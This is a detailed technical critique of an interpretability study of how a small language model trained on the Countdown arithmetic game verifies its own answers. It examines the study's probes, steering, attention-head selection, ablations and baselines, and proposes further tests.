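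In one puzzle the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. Without steering, the model tries 87 − 38 + 3, gets 52 and writes "not 46". With steering on the third attempt, it writes "52! Yes, we got it!", stops searching and submits 87 − 38 + 3 as its answer. The exclamation mark appears where the model would normally write an opening parenthesis, so the steering must have taken effect before that point. The model had already tried the correct equation, 87 − 38 − 3, in its first line, but it had miscalculated the result as 113 and rejected it.

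A second puzzle went much the same way. The model accepted 66 for a target of 68 with the word "exactly!".

In the third example, the target was 74 and the candidate was again 52. The steered model wrote "52! Indeed," and repeated the equation. It then wrote that it would try another combination, but produced the same equation again, followed by "No luck." Steering had changed the output only briefly before the model went back to rejecting 52. When Lee steered at every later step to prevent this, the model only repeated "Yes! It works!"

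Steering may have changed an internal record of whether the search has succeeded, or it may just have made words like "yes" and "exactly" more likely, after which the model continued from its own text. A model that has just written "Yes, we got it!" would probably stop searching regardless of its earlier hidden state. In the post, Lee leans towards the second explanation, answering "Probably" to the question of whether the direction is just a mixture of synonyms for "correct" and "incorrect". Lee also thinks that inserting the word "exactly!" would probably have worked too. The third puzzle fits this explanation, since a lasting record of success should have prevented the model from writing "No luck."

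One could test this by steering with the average vector for a few words such as "yes" and "exactly", scaled to the same length as the probe vector. If that worked equally well, the probe direction would have no special role. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether any large change to the hidden states disrupts the format.

The steering examples in the paper all push the model towards accepting a candidate, although Lee and colleagues say that adding W[0] can also make it reject a correct one. They present three hand-picked puzzles, give no success rate, and describe steering as a side experiment. They used the probe mainly to search for the 3,600 vectors and later, after converting it to another model's vocabulary space, for similar ones in a 14-billion-parameter model.

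## Finding the attention heads that look back at the target

The valid vectors can respond to a match only if attention heads have brought the target to the candidate's position. Lee and colleagues guessed that these heads attend directly from the candidate to the target in the prompt. They first selected all the heads that do this, then ranked them by how strongly their weights activate the valid vectors.

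### A filter on attention

Lee and colleagues examined each head's attention weights whenever the model had just written a correct candidate, and kept every head that met one condition:

attention from the candidate to the target in the prompt ≥ 0.10

This threshold is high because the text may be about 250 tokens long by the second or third attempt, and a head that spread its attention evenly would put only 0.4% on each token. The filter selects 33 of the model's 576 heads. One is in layer 31, and the rest are in layer 22 or earlier. The valid vectors usually occur between layers 18 and 36, so most of these heads come early enough to influence them.

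Lee had already made a rougher selection by eye in March 2025. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* shows attention plots for one puzzle, with the numbers 11, 5 and 68 and the target 62, just after the model has written a correct 62. Some heads attended to earlier copies of 62, and Lee picked 29 of these heads, a choice the post describes as arbitrary. Switching them off made the model reject the correct answer.

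The two selections overlap a good deal. The paper's appendix names 29 different heads in its lists of subsets, and 21 of those were also picked by hand. The later filter returned no heads in layer 25, so it excluded two that were hand-picked. The selections may differ partly because the filter counts only attention to the target number in the prompt. In the puzzle with target 62, the number also appears in the "(not 62)" after the first attempt, and a head that attends to this nearer copy would stand out in the plots used for hand-picking.

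An attention filter can also miss heads that matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* compares ways of finding the heads that fetch an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few words. Its method scores each head by how far its output pushes towards the answer token, contrasting the relevant passage with the rest of the text. Removing the top 50 heads by this score cut Qwen3-8B's answer quality, measured by word overlap, from 0.401 to 0. Removing the top 50 by the best attention-based method left it at 0.292. Countdown is an easier case for an attention filter because the candidate and the target are the same digits. Still, the filter would miss a head that puts 8% of its attention on the target and writes a strong signal, or one that reads the target from a position to which an earlier head has copied it.

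### The name "previous-token head"

Lee and colleagues call the heads that pass the filter "previous-token heads", which is confusing because the term has a different meaning in the research they take it from. That research is about induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes how an induction head does this together with a previous-token head, where "previous" means one position back. The previous-token head first copies information from each token to the token right after it, so that the position of B also holds a record of A. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to find B.

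The heads in Lee and colleagues' paper attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, however far back it is. Circuit researchers call such heads "duplicate-token heads" and distinguish them from "previous-token heads". In the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, the text mentions John twice. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record its position, while previous-token heads copy "John" to the word after it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses both terms this way, listing three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads for this circuit.

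In the usual sense, a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, so at the "8" of a candidate 28 it attends to the "2". Anyone who tried to repeat the work by searching Qwen2.5-3B for heads of that kind would get a different list.

"Duplicate-token head" may not be right either, because the filter uses only correct candidates. When a candidate is correct, the target is also the earlier copy of the current number. A head that attends to the target after every attempt would therefore pass the filter, and so would a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. Applying the filter to wrong candidates too would separate them. "Target-attending heads" is a safer name because it describes what the filter measures without assuming why the heads attend to the target.

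There are some hints that the heads do more than match single tokens. In the puzzle with target 62, the model writes 52 on the way to its first result, so the candidate's final "2" also matches an earlier "2" that has nothing to do with the target. A head that matched single digits would split its attention between that "2" and the one in the target. The three duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small are also all in the first four of its twelve layers, whereas the heads that matter most in the Countdown model are about halfway through its layers. Attention weights alone can't show what operation these heads perform.

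### When a neuron is active

Thirty-three heads is still a lot to explain. To narrow the list, Lee and colleagues asked which heads write something that the valid neurons respond to. They borrowed the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the set of hidden states that give a neuron a positive activation. Let g be the neuron's gate weights and u its up-projection weights (the second set by which the layer multiplies the hidden state). The activation is

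m = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the receptive field is every x for which m is above zero. SiLU always has the same sign as its input, so m is positive exactly when g · x and u · x are both positive or both negative.

The fields of several neurons overlap in a region where all of them are active. Lee and colleagues call this region a polytope (a many-dimensional shape with flat sides) and propose that the hidden state enters it when the model has verified a solution. On this view, the target-attending heads move the hidden state into the polytope when the task is Countdown, and other components might do so in other tasks.

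This picture is useful, but its definition of a receptive field is loose. If x is in a neuron's receptive field, then so is −x, because reversing the hidden state flips the signs of both g · x and u · x. With g · x = 2 and u · x = 1, the activation is 1.76 at x and 0.24 at −x, so the neuron writes about seven times more at x. The overlap region also requires every neuron in the set to be active, which is a strict condition for a few hundred neurons. The ranking that Lee and colleagues derive from this idea uses an average instead, so a head can rank high by strongly activating a few of the neurons and leaving the rest inactive.

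### Scoring a head by its weights

The score combines two sets of fixed weights and needs no text. Let M be the head's OV part, W_O · W_V, which turns the vector at the attended position into what the head writes. For each of N valid neurons, Lee and colleagues multiply M into the neuron's gate and up-projection weights, and then average:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢM) · (uᵢM)

M is a matrix, so gᵢM and uᵢM are vectors with one entry per coordinate of the hidden state. The formula is most naturally read as applying SiLU to each entry of gᵢM and then taking the dot product with uᵢM. This is equivalent to giving the head an input that is 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else, passing its output straight to the neuron, and summing the neuron's activations over all coordinates.

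With only two coordinates, the calculation fits on a page. Take a neuron with g = (2, 0) and u = (1, 1), and three heads:

- Head A keeps the first number and drops the second, so (a, b) becomes (a, 0).
- Head B keeps only the second, so (a, b) becomes (0, b).
- Head C turns (a, b) into (−a, 2a).

Head A maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 0). The gate receives 2, and SiLU(2) is 1.76. The other factor is 1, so the activation is 1.76. Head A maps the input (0, 1) to (0, 0), which adds nothing, so the head's score is 1.76.

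Head B maps (1, 0) to zero and (0, 1) to itself. The gate uses only the first coordinate, which is 0 in both cases, so the score is 0. Head C maps (1, 0) to (−1, 2). The gate receives −2, which SiLU turns into −0.24. The other factor is −1 + 2 = 1, so Head C's score is −0.24, the lowest of the three.

Adding a second neuron can reverse this ranking. Suppose it has g = (0, 2) and u = (0, 1). Head C's output of (−1, 2) gives this neuron a gate input of 4 and an activation of 3.93 × 2 = 7.86.

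| Head | First neuron | Second neuron | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.76 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| C | −0.24 | 7.86 | 3.81 |

Head C moves from last place to first because the average now includes one more neuron. The choice of N also matters in the real model.

Lee and colleagues adapted their score from the "composition score", which measures how strongly the output weights of one component feed the input weights of a later one. Unlike the composition score, theirs isn't divided by the size of both sets of weights, so a head with large weights has an advantage regardless of the direction it writes in.

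### What the score leaves out

The score uses no information about the target, since it sums the head's effect over 2,048 artificial inputs that need not resemble the hidden state at a real target. If the toy model stored the target in the second coordinate, as (0, 1), head A would write nothing when it looked at the target, despite its score of 1.76 on the first neuron. The attention filter ensures that a head looks at the target, and the score estimates how its outputs generally affect the valid neurons, but neither measures what the head copies from the target.

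Lee and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. One is that the score treats each head separately. In the toy model, suppose heads A and B both attend to a position with the vector (1, 1). Head A writes (1, 0), which on its own gives the first neuron an activation of 1.76. Head B writes (0, 1), which on its own gives an activation of 0. Together they write (1, 1), and the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. Head B has a score of 0 for this neuron, yet removing it would halve the activation. If the Countdown model compares two numbers by combining the outputs of different heads, the score could easily miss one of those heads.

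The other simplification is that the score ignores everything between the head and the neuron. Before each MLP, layer normalisation rescales the hidden state. If that shrank head A's output to a tenth of its size, the first neuron's activation would fall from 1.76 to about 0.011, a factor of 160, because the activation is the product of two factors that both shrink tenfold, and SiLU reduces one of them further. A head in layer 5 and a neuron in layer 27 also have more than twenty layers between them, each of which can amplify, cancel or rewrite the head's output. The score is probably more trustworthy for heads close to the valid neurons, which could be one reason it favours layer 17.

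Because the score leaves out so much, it works best for deciding which heads to test first. Lee and colleagues remove the top-ranked head and test whether the model still accepts correct candidates, then remove the second as well and test again, continuing until the model fails in every test case.

### Three heads in layer 17

With N = 200, removing only three heads (L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10) was enough to make the model nearly always reject correct candidates. These are about 0.5% of the model's heads. All three were already on Lee's hand-picked list of 29, so the score mainly showed how few of those heads need to be removed.

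"As few as three" is the best result from several attempts. The paper's appendix repeats the stepwise removal with other values of N and with three other rankings. The first ranks heads by how much attention they give the target. The second compares each head's OV part with the average gate and up-projection weights of the valid neurons, and the third compares it with the probe vector. The criterion in these tests includes partial successes, in which the model rejects a correct candidate but then accepts it.

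| Ranking | Heads removed | Layer-17 heads from the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Score, N = 200 | 3 | all three |
| Score, N = 100 | 6 | all three |
| Attention to the target | 8 | L17H14, L17H10 |
| Score, N = 300 | 12 | all three |
| Score, N = 50 | 15 | all three |
| Similarity to gate and up-projection weights | 17 | L17H14, L17H11 |
| Similarity to the probe vector | 17 | all three |

The row for N = 100 mistakenly gives the number of heads as 100 but lists six. The 100 is presumably the value of N copied into the wrong column, since only 33 heads were available. The main text of the revised paper gives 33 as the number of target-attending heads, but the appendix gives 25, as the first version did. The 25 looks like a leftover from that version, because the subsets in the appendix contain 29 different heads between them, which is possible with 33 heads but not with 25.

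Sorting by attention alone requires eight heads, fewer than the more elaborate score requires when it averages over N = 50 or N = 300 neurons. It isn't clear why averaging over 200 neurons should work best, and the result gets worse with fewer or more. Without the run at N = 200, the headline result would have been six heads.

### What it means that different subsets work

These alternatives are one reason Lee and colleagues don't claim to have a full circuit. But the subsets are more alike than their sizes suggest, since five of the seven contain all three layer-17 heads. If the paper lists heads in the order they were removed, every run that uses the score ends when the last of these three is removed: L17H14 (fifteenth) at N = 50, L17H11 (sixth) at N = 100, and L17H10 (twelfth) at N = 300. The other heads in these subsets may have contributed very little and been removed only because they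 ranked higher.

The same lists show that removing two of the three heads doesn't fully disable verification. At N = 300, L17H14 and L17H11 had both been removed by the sixth step, but the model still passed some tests until L17H10 was removed too. So no single head is necessary for verification here, not even L17H14, the only head in all seven subsets. The group of three is necessary in the sense that the model fails without it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing L17H14 and L17H11 can't have changed L17H10's output to make up for their loss. L17H10 must either have contributed to verification all along or have had help from later layers.

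Two subsets break the model when removed, even though each leaves one of the three layer-17 heads in place. The subset chosen by sorting on attention contains eight heads and leaves L17H11 intact. Four of the eight are in layers 4, 5 and 13, so they may supply information that L17H11 needs to produce a useful output. The 17-head subset that spares L17H10 also includes many heads from earlier layers. If these earlier heads do feed the layer-17 heads, the target-attending heads work in sequence as well as in parallel, and it would be misleading to call some of them "alternatives" to the layer-17 heads.

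Wang and colleagues' path patching could test whether two attention heads belong to one chain. It replaces a head's output with its output from a different prompt, but only along chosen routes to later components. In Countdown, a researcher could change only what L13H6 passes to L17H11. If the model then behaved as though L17H11 were missing, the two heads would belong to one chain.

The probe ranking is harder to explain because its list includes all three layer-17 heads by ninth place but continues to seventeen heads. Either the list isn't in order of removal, or removing other heads along with the three can partly restore the model's ability to accept a correct candidate. The second explanation is plausible because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that make the right answer less likely. If the Countdown model has heads that make "not" more likely, removing them would make "this"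 more likely.

The number three would be more informative alongside a baseline that removes heads in random order. If the model failed only once all three layer-17 heads were gone, a random order of the 33 heads would cause failure after about 25 removals on average, so even the rankings that need 17 heads probably carry some information. An exhaustive search of small sets would also help and is practical, since 33 heads form only 528 pairs and 5,456 triples. Testing every pair would show whether three is the minimum or just the smallest number these rankings reached.

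## Switching components off and measuring the effect

The three layer-17 heads attend to the target, and their weights feed the valid vectors, but neither fact shows that the Countdown model depends on them. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues switched the heads off just as the model was about to output a verdict. They did the same with the valid and invalid vectors, and with random heads for comparison.

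### How the test works

The test set has 300 puzzles that the intact model solved and accepted. For each puzzle, the model generates 100 tokens. Every time it finishes an attempt and is about to write "(this works)" or something like "(not 28)", the researchers switch off the chosen components. They set vectors to zero directly, and for a head they set the output weights W_O to zero, so it attends to the same tokens as before but adds nothing to the hidden state.

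Lee and colleagues then measure the intervention success rate, which is how often the model fails to accept a solution it has found within the 100 tokens. They count it as a partial success when the model rejects a correct candidate and then accepts it anyway, as in "62 (not 62) So, the answer is 68 - 11 + 5".

A hundred tokens are enough for only three or four attempts, so the test counts switching off these heads as a full success even if the model would have corrected itself on the sixth attempt. Lee and colleagues write that the model keeps searching indefinitely without these heads, but a window this short can't establish that.

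The timing of the intervention also affects how to interpret the partial successes. As described, the components are off when a verdict is due and back on a few tokens later. A model that writes "(not 62) So, the answer is" may therefore be correcting itself with the same heads it normally uses, but later. Keeping the heads off until the end of the response would show whether the late correction depends on them.

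### What each removal did

Lee and colleagues show the success rates in a bar chart with no values printed on the bars, so the last column of this table gives the results as they describe them in words.

| Components removed | Amount | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Valid vectors, layers 18 to 36 | 50 per layer | Weaker than removing both kinds |
| Valid and invalid vectors | 100 per layer | Stronger than valid vectors alone |
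| All target-attending heads | 33 heads | Near perfect |
| L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 | 3 heads | Near perfect, and 100% with partial successes |
| Random heads, average of five draws | 33 heads | Bar only |
| Random heads, average of five draws | 3 heads | Bar only |

The two random baselines get no comment in the text, although the argument needs those bars to be much lower than the others.

The 100% score for the three heads is partly a result of how they were chosen. Lee and colleagues removed heads in ranked order until this test gave a perfect score, and they don't mention using separate puzzles for the final measurement. The procedure had little room to overfit because it followed a fixed list and stopped at the third head, but new puzzles would give a fairer estimate. Even then, 300 cases without an exception would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 1%.

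The effect of zeroing the valid vectors is less clear because the revised paper gives three different values for the resulting probability of "this" at the last layer, where it is normally 0.98. The main text gives 0.70. The caption of the main logit-lens chart gives 0.54, which matches the chart. The caption of the appendix version, which shows more layers, gives 0.51.

The last value looks like a leftover, because an earlier version of the main chart also has 0.51. More importantly, "not" has the remaining 0.49 in the earlier chart, so the model is almost evenly split between accepting and rejecting. In the revised chart, "not" has only 0.03, while "yes" has 0.31 and "works" has 0.04. Going by the revised chart, the words for acceptance still add up to 0.89, so the model still accepts, and zeroing the valid vectors mostly makes it less certain which of those words to use. The 0.70 matches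 neither chart.

### The altered trace for target 62

In the puzzle with the numbers 11, 5 and 68 and the target 62, the intact model misses on its first attempt and then finds 68 − 11 + 5, which it marks "(this works)". With heads switched off, its first five attempts go as follows:

| Line | Combination tried | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 − 11 − 5 | 47 | "(not 62)" |
| 2 | 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | "(not 62 - 11 + 5)" |
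| 3 | 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | "(not 62 + 11 - 5)" |
| 4 | 68 + 11 − 5 | 74 | "(not 62)" |
| 5 | 68 + 11 + 5 | 84 | "(not 62)" |

The first line is the same as in the normal response, including its arithmetic error (the correct result is 52). In the second line, the model gets 62 but writes "not" where it would normally write "this". The format requires the target after "not", and the model correctly writes 62. It should then close the parenthesis, but it continues with "- 11 + 5", as if 62 were the first number of the equation it has just tried. In the third line, it repeats the equation, rejects it again and adds a slightly different tail. The next two candidates are wrong, and the model rejects them in the usual format.

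The same lines appear in *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, where Lee switched off the 29 hand-picked heads. That version continues for several more lines, through 743, 149.6 and 11.18, with correct arithmetic and a rejection each time. So the model can still calculate, keep to its layout and copy the target from the context, but at least in this puzzle, it can no longer write "this" after a match.

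The odd tails appear only after correct candidates, which is weak evidence that the model doesn't treat 62 exactly like an ordinary miss. Another part of the network may still detect the match. Alternatively, the text itself may cause the tails, because the model would rarely have produced "62 (not 62" during training and may not have learned a consistent way to continue it.

### Heads first, MLP second

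Removing the three heads also reduces the activations of the top valid vectors at correct candidates. In Lee and colleagues' plot, which has a scale from −5 to 15, most activations fall to around zero and many become negative. Some neurons that normally push towards success therefore push towards failure.

The logit lens shows a similar effect. With the heads off, the last layer after a correct candidate has "not" at 0.21 and a blank space at 0.18, close to the 0.25 and 0.18 seen after a real miss in the intact model. In the layers just before, the top words include Chinese for "does not match" and "not satisfied", and "SUCCESS" no longer appears among them. Switching the heads off therefore changes these layers as well as the final choice of word.

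The three heads act before the MLP neurons because the heads are in layer 17 and the valid vectors in this test are in layers 18 to 36. Information at a given position only moves upwards through the layers, so removing the heads can affect the vectors, but zeroing the vectors can't change what the heads write there.

Zeroing the valid vectors does much less damage than removing the heads, so the heads must also affect the verdict by routes other than these neurons, for example through neurons outside the top 50 in each layer or through later heads. A direct test would remove the heads but hold the valid vectors at their normal activations. If the model then wrote "this" again, the vectors would be enough to carry the signal. Lee and colleagues ran each removal separately but didn't run this test.

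### Why removing the failure vectors adds to the effect

Zeroing the invalid vectors makes the model less able to accept a correct answer, even though these vectors push towards failure. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the slightly negative activations that SiLU gives to inactive neurons, which reverse the vectors so that they push weakly towards success.

A small effect from one neuron matters if many neurons have the same effect. Suppose one valid neuron is active, with a gate input of 3 and a second factor of 2. SiLU(3) is 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. Suppose also that ten invalid neurons are inactive, like the one in the earlier example, each with a gate input of −1, a second factor of 2 and an activation of −0.54. Assume that each unit of activation raises the lead of "this" over "not" by one for the valid neuron and lowers it by one for the invalid neurons, and that the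 rest of the network contributes −2 to the lead.

| Condition | Lead of "this" over "not" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −2 + 5.7 + 5.4 = 9.1 | this |
| Valid neuron zeroed | −2 + 5.4 = 3.4 | this |
| Both kinds zeroed | −2 | not |

With the valid neuron gone, the ten inactive neurons are enough to keep the verdict at "this". Zeroing them as well flips it.

The example depends on gate inputs near −1, because SiLU approaches zero for strongly negative inputs; SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. If the gate inputs were −5, the ten neurons would add only about 0.7 in total. Zeroing the valid neuron alone would then bring the lead to −1.3, and the invalid neurons would make no difference to the verdict. The explanation therefore requires the invalid neurons' gate inputs to be only mildly negative at correct candidates.

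The damage in the second condition may also come simply from removing more vectors. Lee and colleagues limited the first condition to layers 18 to 36, which makes 950 vectors. They mention no such limit for the second condition, and the share they give for it, 0.9% of the model's vectors, matches 3,600 vectors across all 36 layers. (The percentages may just be imprecise, since the share they give for the first condition would also fit all 36 layers.) If the second condition did include the early layers, it removed nearly four times as many vectors, including some that act before the heads in layer 17. Even with equal layers, it removed twice as many. There is no baseline that removes random neurons, so we can't tell how much damage would come from the number alone.

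Two further runs could settle whether the SiLU explanation is right. The first would zero only the invalid vectors, which should lower the probability of "this" if the explanation holds. The second would zero only those vectors' negative gate values, as ReLU does. If both runs had the same effect, the small negative values would be the cause.

### A model that always writes "not" would pass

The test set contains only puzzles that the model had solved, and the success rate counts only rejections of correct candidates. An intervention that made the model always write "not" would therefore score 100%. Lowering the score for "this" by hand would have the same result, though it has nothing to do with comparing numbers. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether removing the heads makes the model accept wrong candidates. The trace for 62 suggests that removing them doesn't, and that the model rejects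 candidates by default when the heads contribute nothing.

The altered model rejects good steps at a rate close to 1. If it accepts bad steps at a rate close to 0, the two error rates add up to about 1, and by Yu and colleagues' result on when a check is worth having, its verdict is no more useful than a guess. It seems fair to call that disabling verification, but the verdict could become useless in two different ways.

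Suppose the intact model scores "this" 6 higher than "not" after a match and 6 lower after a miss. If removing the heads destroys the comparison, the difference becomes the same in both cases, say −6. If removing them only lowers the score of "this" by 8 everywhere, the difference becomes −2 after a match and −14 after a miss. The model rejects everything in both scenarios, but in the second it still distinguishes matches from misses as well as before, and the heads had only been raising the score of "this" by the same amount in every case.

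The logit-lens values suggest that the first scenario is more likely, because the altered model's output after a match looks so much like its output after a real miss. A researcher could settle this by adding wrong candidates to the test, including near misses such as 61 and 63 for a target of 62, and reporting the lead of "this" over "not" for correct and wrong candidates separately. This would take very little work, because the model's own responses contain several wrong candidates for every correct one.

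### Random heads from anywhere in the network

The random baselines help rule out the possibility that the model fails whenever it loses any three heads, but they are less useful for ruling out that it fails whenever it loses three from the middle layers. All but one of the target-attending heads are in layer 22 or earlier, whereas Lee and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole network, and more than a third of all heads are above layer 22. A random draw of three heads has about an 8% chance of including at least one from layer 17, so the odds are roughly two to one that none of the five draws included one.

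Other studies use stricter comparisons. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examines how language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters take their final answer from the last number in their reasoning. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing the five heads most implicated in this copying cut accuracy from 99% to 79%. Zeroing random sets of five heads, spread over the layers in a similar way, left accuracy at 99%. Liu extended this comparison to 1,000 random sets, whereas Lee and colleagues used five.

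Matching heads by layer doesn't account for differences in the size of their outputs. Removing a head that writes large outputs disturbs the model whatever the head's function. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a study of GPT-2 small, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the heads of interest in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change to the model's output.

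For Countdown, one could match removals on how much they change the model's predictions elsewhere in its response, since matching on damage to the verdict would defeat the purpose. A simpler control would be to remove each of the 286 possible sets of three from the other 13 heads in layer 17. Some of these heads also attend to the target, which makes the comparison more demanding.

### Zero is an unusual value

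Setting a head's output to zero removes more than the information the head carries. A head's output is often a fairly constant value plus a small variation that depends on the input, and later layers have adapted in training to the constant part. Suppose a head writes 5.5 after a match and 4.5 after a miss, so that the signal is the difference of 1. Zeroing the head puts its output 4.5 below the lowest value the later layers normally receive, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

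Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average instead of zero, which keeps the constant part. The two methods can give very different results. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Liu tested, zeroing head L14H4 reduced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, but replacing its output with the average reduced it by only 0.5. Most of the drop from zeroing apparently came from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of the head's contribution.

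Larger sets of heads gave more consistent results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a close relative of the Countdown model, zeroing the top five heads had no effect. Replacing the top 20 with their averages, a gentler method, lowered performance by 33.5 points, which Liu gives as 43% of the loss from zeroing.

Lee and colleagues switched heads off only by zeroing them. Three heads in one layer are closer to the single-head case, where the methods disagreed most. The altered trace is somewhat reassuring because a badly disrupted model would be unlikely to keep writing tidy lines. But if the heads were off only at the verdict, we would expect tidy lines elsewhere anyway. I guess the three heads would still matter under mean ablation, but the effect would probably not appear at a near-perfect rate in every variant of the test.

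One has to choose the average with care. If there are four misses for every match, the head in the example has an average of 4.7, which is close to its value after a miss. Inserting 4.7 would therefore amount to giving the model a "no match" signal. The model would respond appropriately to that signal by rejecting correct candidates, but the result would be easy to misread. An average over equal numbers of matches and misses would be 5, halfway between the head's values after a match and after a miss.

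Activation patching avoids the problem of choosing a replacement value, and it also tests sufficiency. A researcher could copy the three heads' outputs after a match, insert them after a miss and see whether the model then writes "this". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) combined the two kinds of test on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solved word problems. Copying the outputs of single heads had no meaningful effect, but copying those of a larger set together moved the model towards its step-by-step behaviour. Outputs copied from a different problem worked less well, and random values didn't work.

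Copying the heads' output from one problem into another would be especially informative in Countdown, where the two puzzles can have different targets. If output copied from a puzzle where the result matched the target made the model accept a wrong result in a puzzle with a different target, the heads would be writing a signal that means something like "these are equal". If the copy had this effect only within the same puzzle, the heads would more likely be passing on the target's digits for later layers to compare.

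### Backup components

The effect of removing a component can also understate its importance, if backup heads take over its work. Gong and colleagues measured this in the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, where three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name "Mary". Removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss, with their combined contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68.

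To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost the main heads S:

growth of u = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u alone

A backup head has little effect in the intact model but a large effect once the components it backs up are switched off. An irrelevant head has little effect in both cases. Ranking heads by the increase in their effect identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

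Any backups the model has don't undermine the main result in Countdown, because they don't restore the verdict when all three layer-17 heads are off. But backups may have made other components look less important than they are. Zeroing the valid vectors may have had a modest effect because other neurons or later heads compensated, in which case the vectors normally play a larger role than the test suggests.

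The single layer-17 heads are harder to interpret, because redundancy can look like backup. Suppose each of the three adds 2 to the lead of "this", and everything else contributes −1. The lead is then 5 with all three heads, 3 with two, 1 with one and −1 with none. The verdict stays at "this" until the last head is removed, although each head contributes the same amount throughout and no component changes to compensate. Measuring the effect by the verdict word would make the growth score misleading here, since removing the last head would appear to have the whole effect. If the effect is measured by the lead, the growth is zero, because each removal lowers the lead by 2.

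Researchers can also freeze the suspected backups, holding them at the outputs they had in the intact model so that they can't respond to a component's removal. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight known backups, the lead of the right name fell by a further 0.57. In Countdown, researchers could zero the valid vectors while freezing the later heads and the remaining neurons. If "this" then lost its lead, the valid vectors would matter much more to the verdict than the original test suggests.

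## What the heads compute when they compare two numbers

Without the three layer-17 heads, the Countdown model rejects correct candidates. This could be because the heads compare the two numbers, fetch one of them, or pass on a comparison made elsewhere in the network.

### Three accounts of the same heads

On the matching account, the comparison takes place in the attention weights. A head at the last digit of the candidate attends to earlier text that matches the candidate. If the target matches, the head directs much of its attention to the target and writes a fixed "found" signal. Otherwise, it attends elsewhere and does not write the signal.

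According to the copying account, the head attends to the target after every attempt, right or wrong. It copies the target number to the candidate's position, and MLP neurons in later layers compare it with the candidate.

On the relay account, earlier layers have already computed whether the candidate is correct, and the heads only convert that result into a form that activates the valid vectors.

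Most of the findings in the Countdown study fit all three accounts. Lee and colleagues selected heads by their attention after correct candidates, when a head of any of the three kinds might attend to the target. Removing the heads would lower the valid vectors' activations whether the heads write "found", the target's digits or a relayed result. The probes' high accuracy in early layers would support the relay account only if the probes detected the comparison itself and not a cue such as a minus sign.

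One printed trace counts against the simplest matching account, in which any earlier copy of the candidate counts as a match. In the puzzle with target 74, the intact model reaches 52 four times in a row. Each 52 after the first has an exact copy on the line above, yet the model still writes "(not 74)". Either the heads match candidates against the target specifically, or another part of the network overrides the false match.

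### What three edits to the text should do

Three edits would help to separate the accounts. The table gives the predictions for a puzzle with target 62.

| Edit | Matching | Copying | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate is 62, but the target in the prompt becomes 28 | Attention to the target falls; "not" | Attention stays on the target and the heads write 28; "not" | "Not", because earlier layers redo the comparison |
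| Candidate is 52 | Attention stays high on the shared "2"; the model may wrongly accept | Attention and output are the same as after any other miss; "not" | Heads pass on whatever earlier layers concluded |
| Earlier lines contain "(not 62)" | Attention spreads over all the copies | Heads can fetch the target from any copy | Marks matter only through the earlier computation |

When the target changes, the verdict alone can't distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict "not". A more precise test would keep the text fixed and change only what the layer-17 heads receive from the target's position. Each head computes a key there, which helps set the attention weight, and a value, which the head copies. A researcher could replace either one with its counterpart from a run with target 28. Swapping the key should turn "this" into "not" if the matching account is right, and swapping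 the value should do so if the copying account is right. On the relay account, neither swap should matter, because the comparison is already complete. The three heads may do different jobs, so it would be worth swapping them one at a time as well as together.

The near miss is informative because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, so 52 and the target, 62, both end in the token "2". A head that matched only this token would treat 52 as correct. If last digits are evenly spread, one miss in ten shares its last digit with the target, and a model that makes five misses before its solution would wrongly stop in about 41% of puzzles (1 − 0.9⁵). Training penalises such stops, so a matching head has probably learned to use more than one digit. An earlier head could copy the tens digit to the units position, so that the model's representation of the "2" in 62 also includes the 6. Testing candidates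 such as 162 and −62 would show how many earlier tokens are copied in this way.

Numbers can also be close in size without sharing a last digit. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three attention heads whose combined output grows as a sentence nears a set length. If the target is 62, a head that compares sizes in this way should respond more to 61 than to 52, while a head that matches last digits should respond more to 52.

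The "(not 62)" marks complicate both tests. By the fifth line, the target appears six times in the context: once in the prompt, once in the model's restatement of the task and four times in the marks. Changing only the prompt would leave five copies of the old number. A researcher can avoid this problem by using puzzles that the model solves on its first line, or can deliberately make the copies differ. If the prompt contains 28, the marks contain 62 and the candidate is 62, the model's verdict should show which copies it relies on. The attention weights would then show whether the layer-17 heads attend to those copies.

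Lee and colleagues ran none of these three tests. They filtered heads by attention, zeroed heads and vectors, measured the valid vectors' activations with the heads off, and steered with the probe. One printed trace contains a near miss, in which the intact model rejects 66 for a target of 68, but this is the easier kind because the last digits differ. A proper near-miss test would need little more than sorting the model's existing responses by which digits agree.

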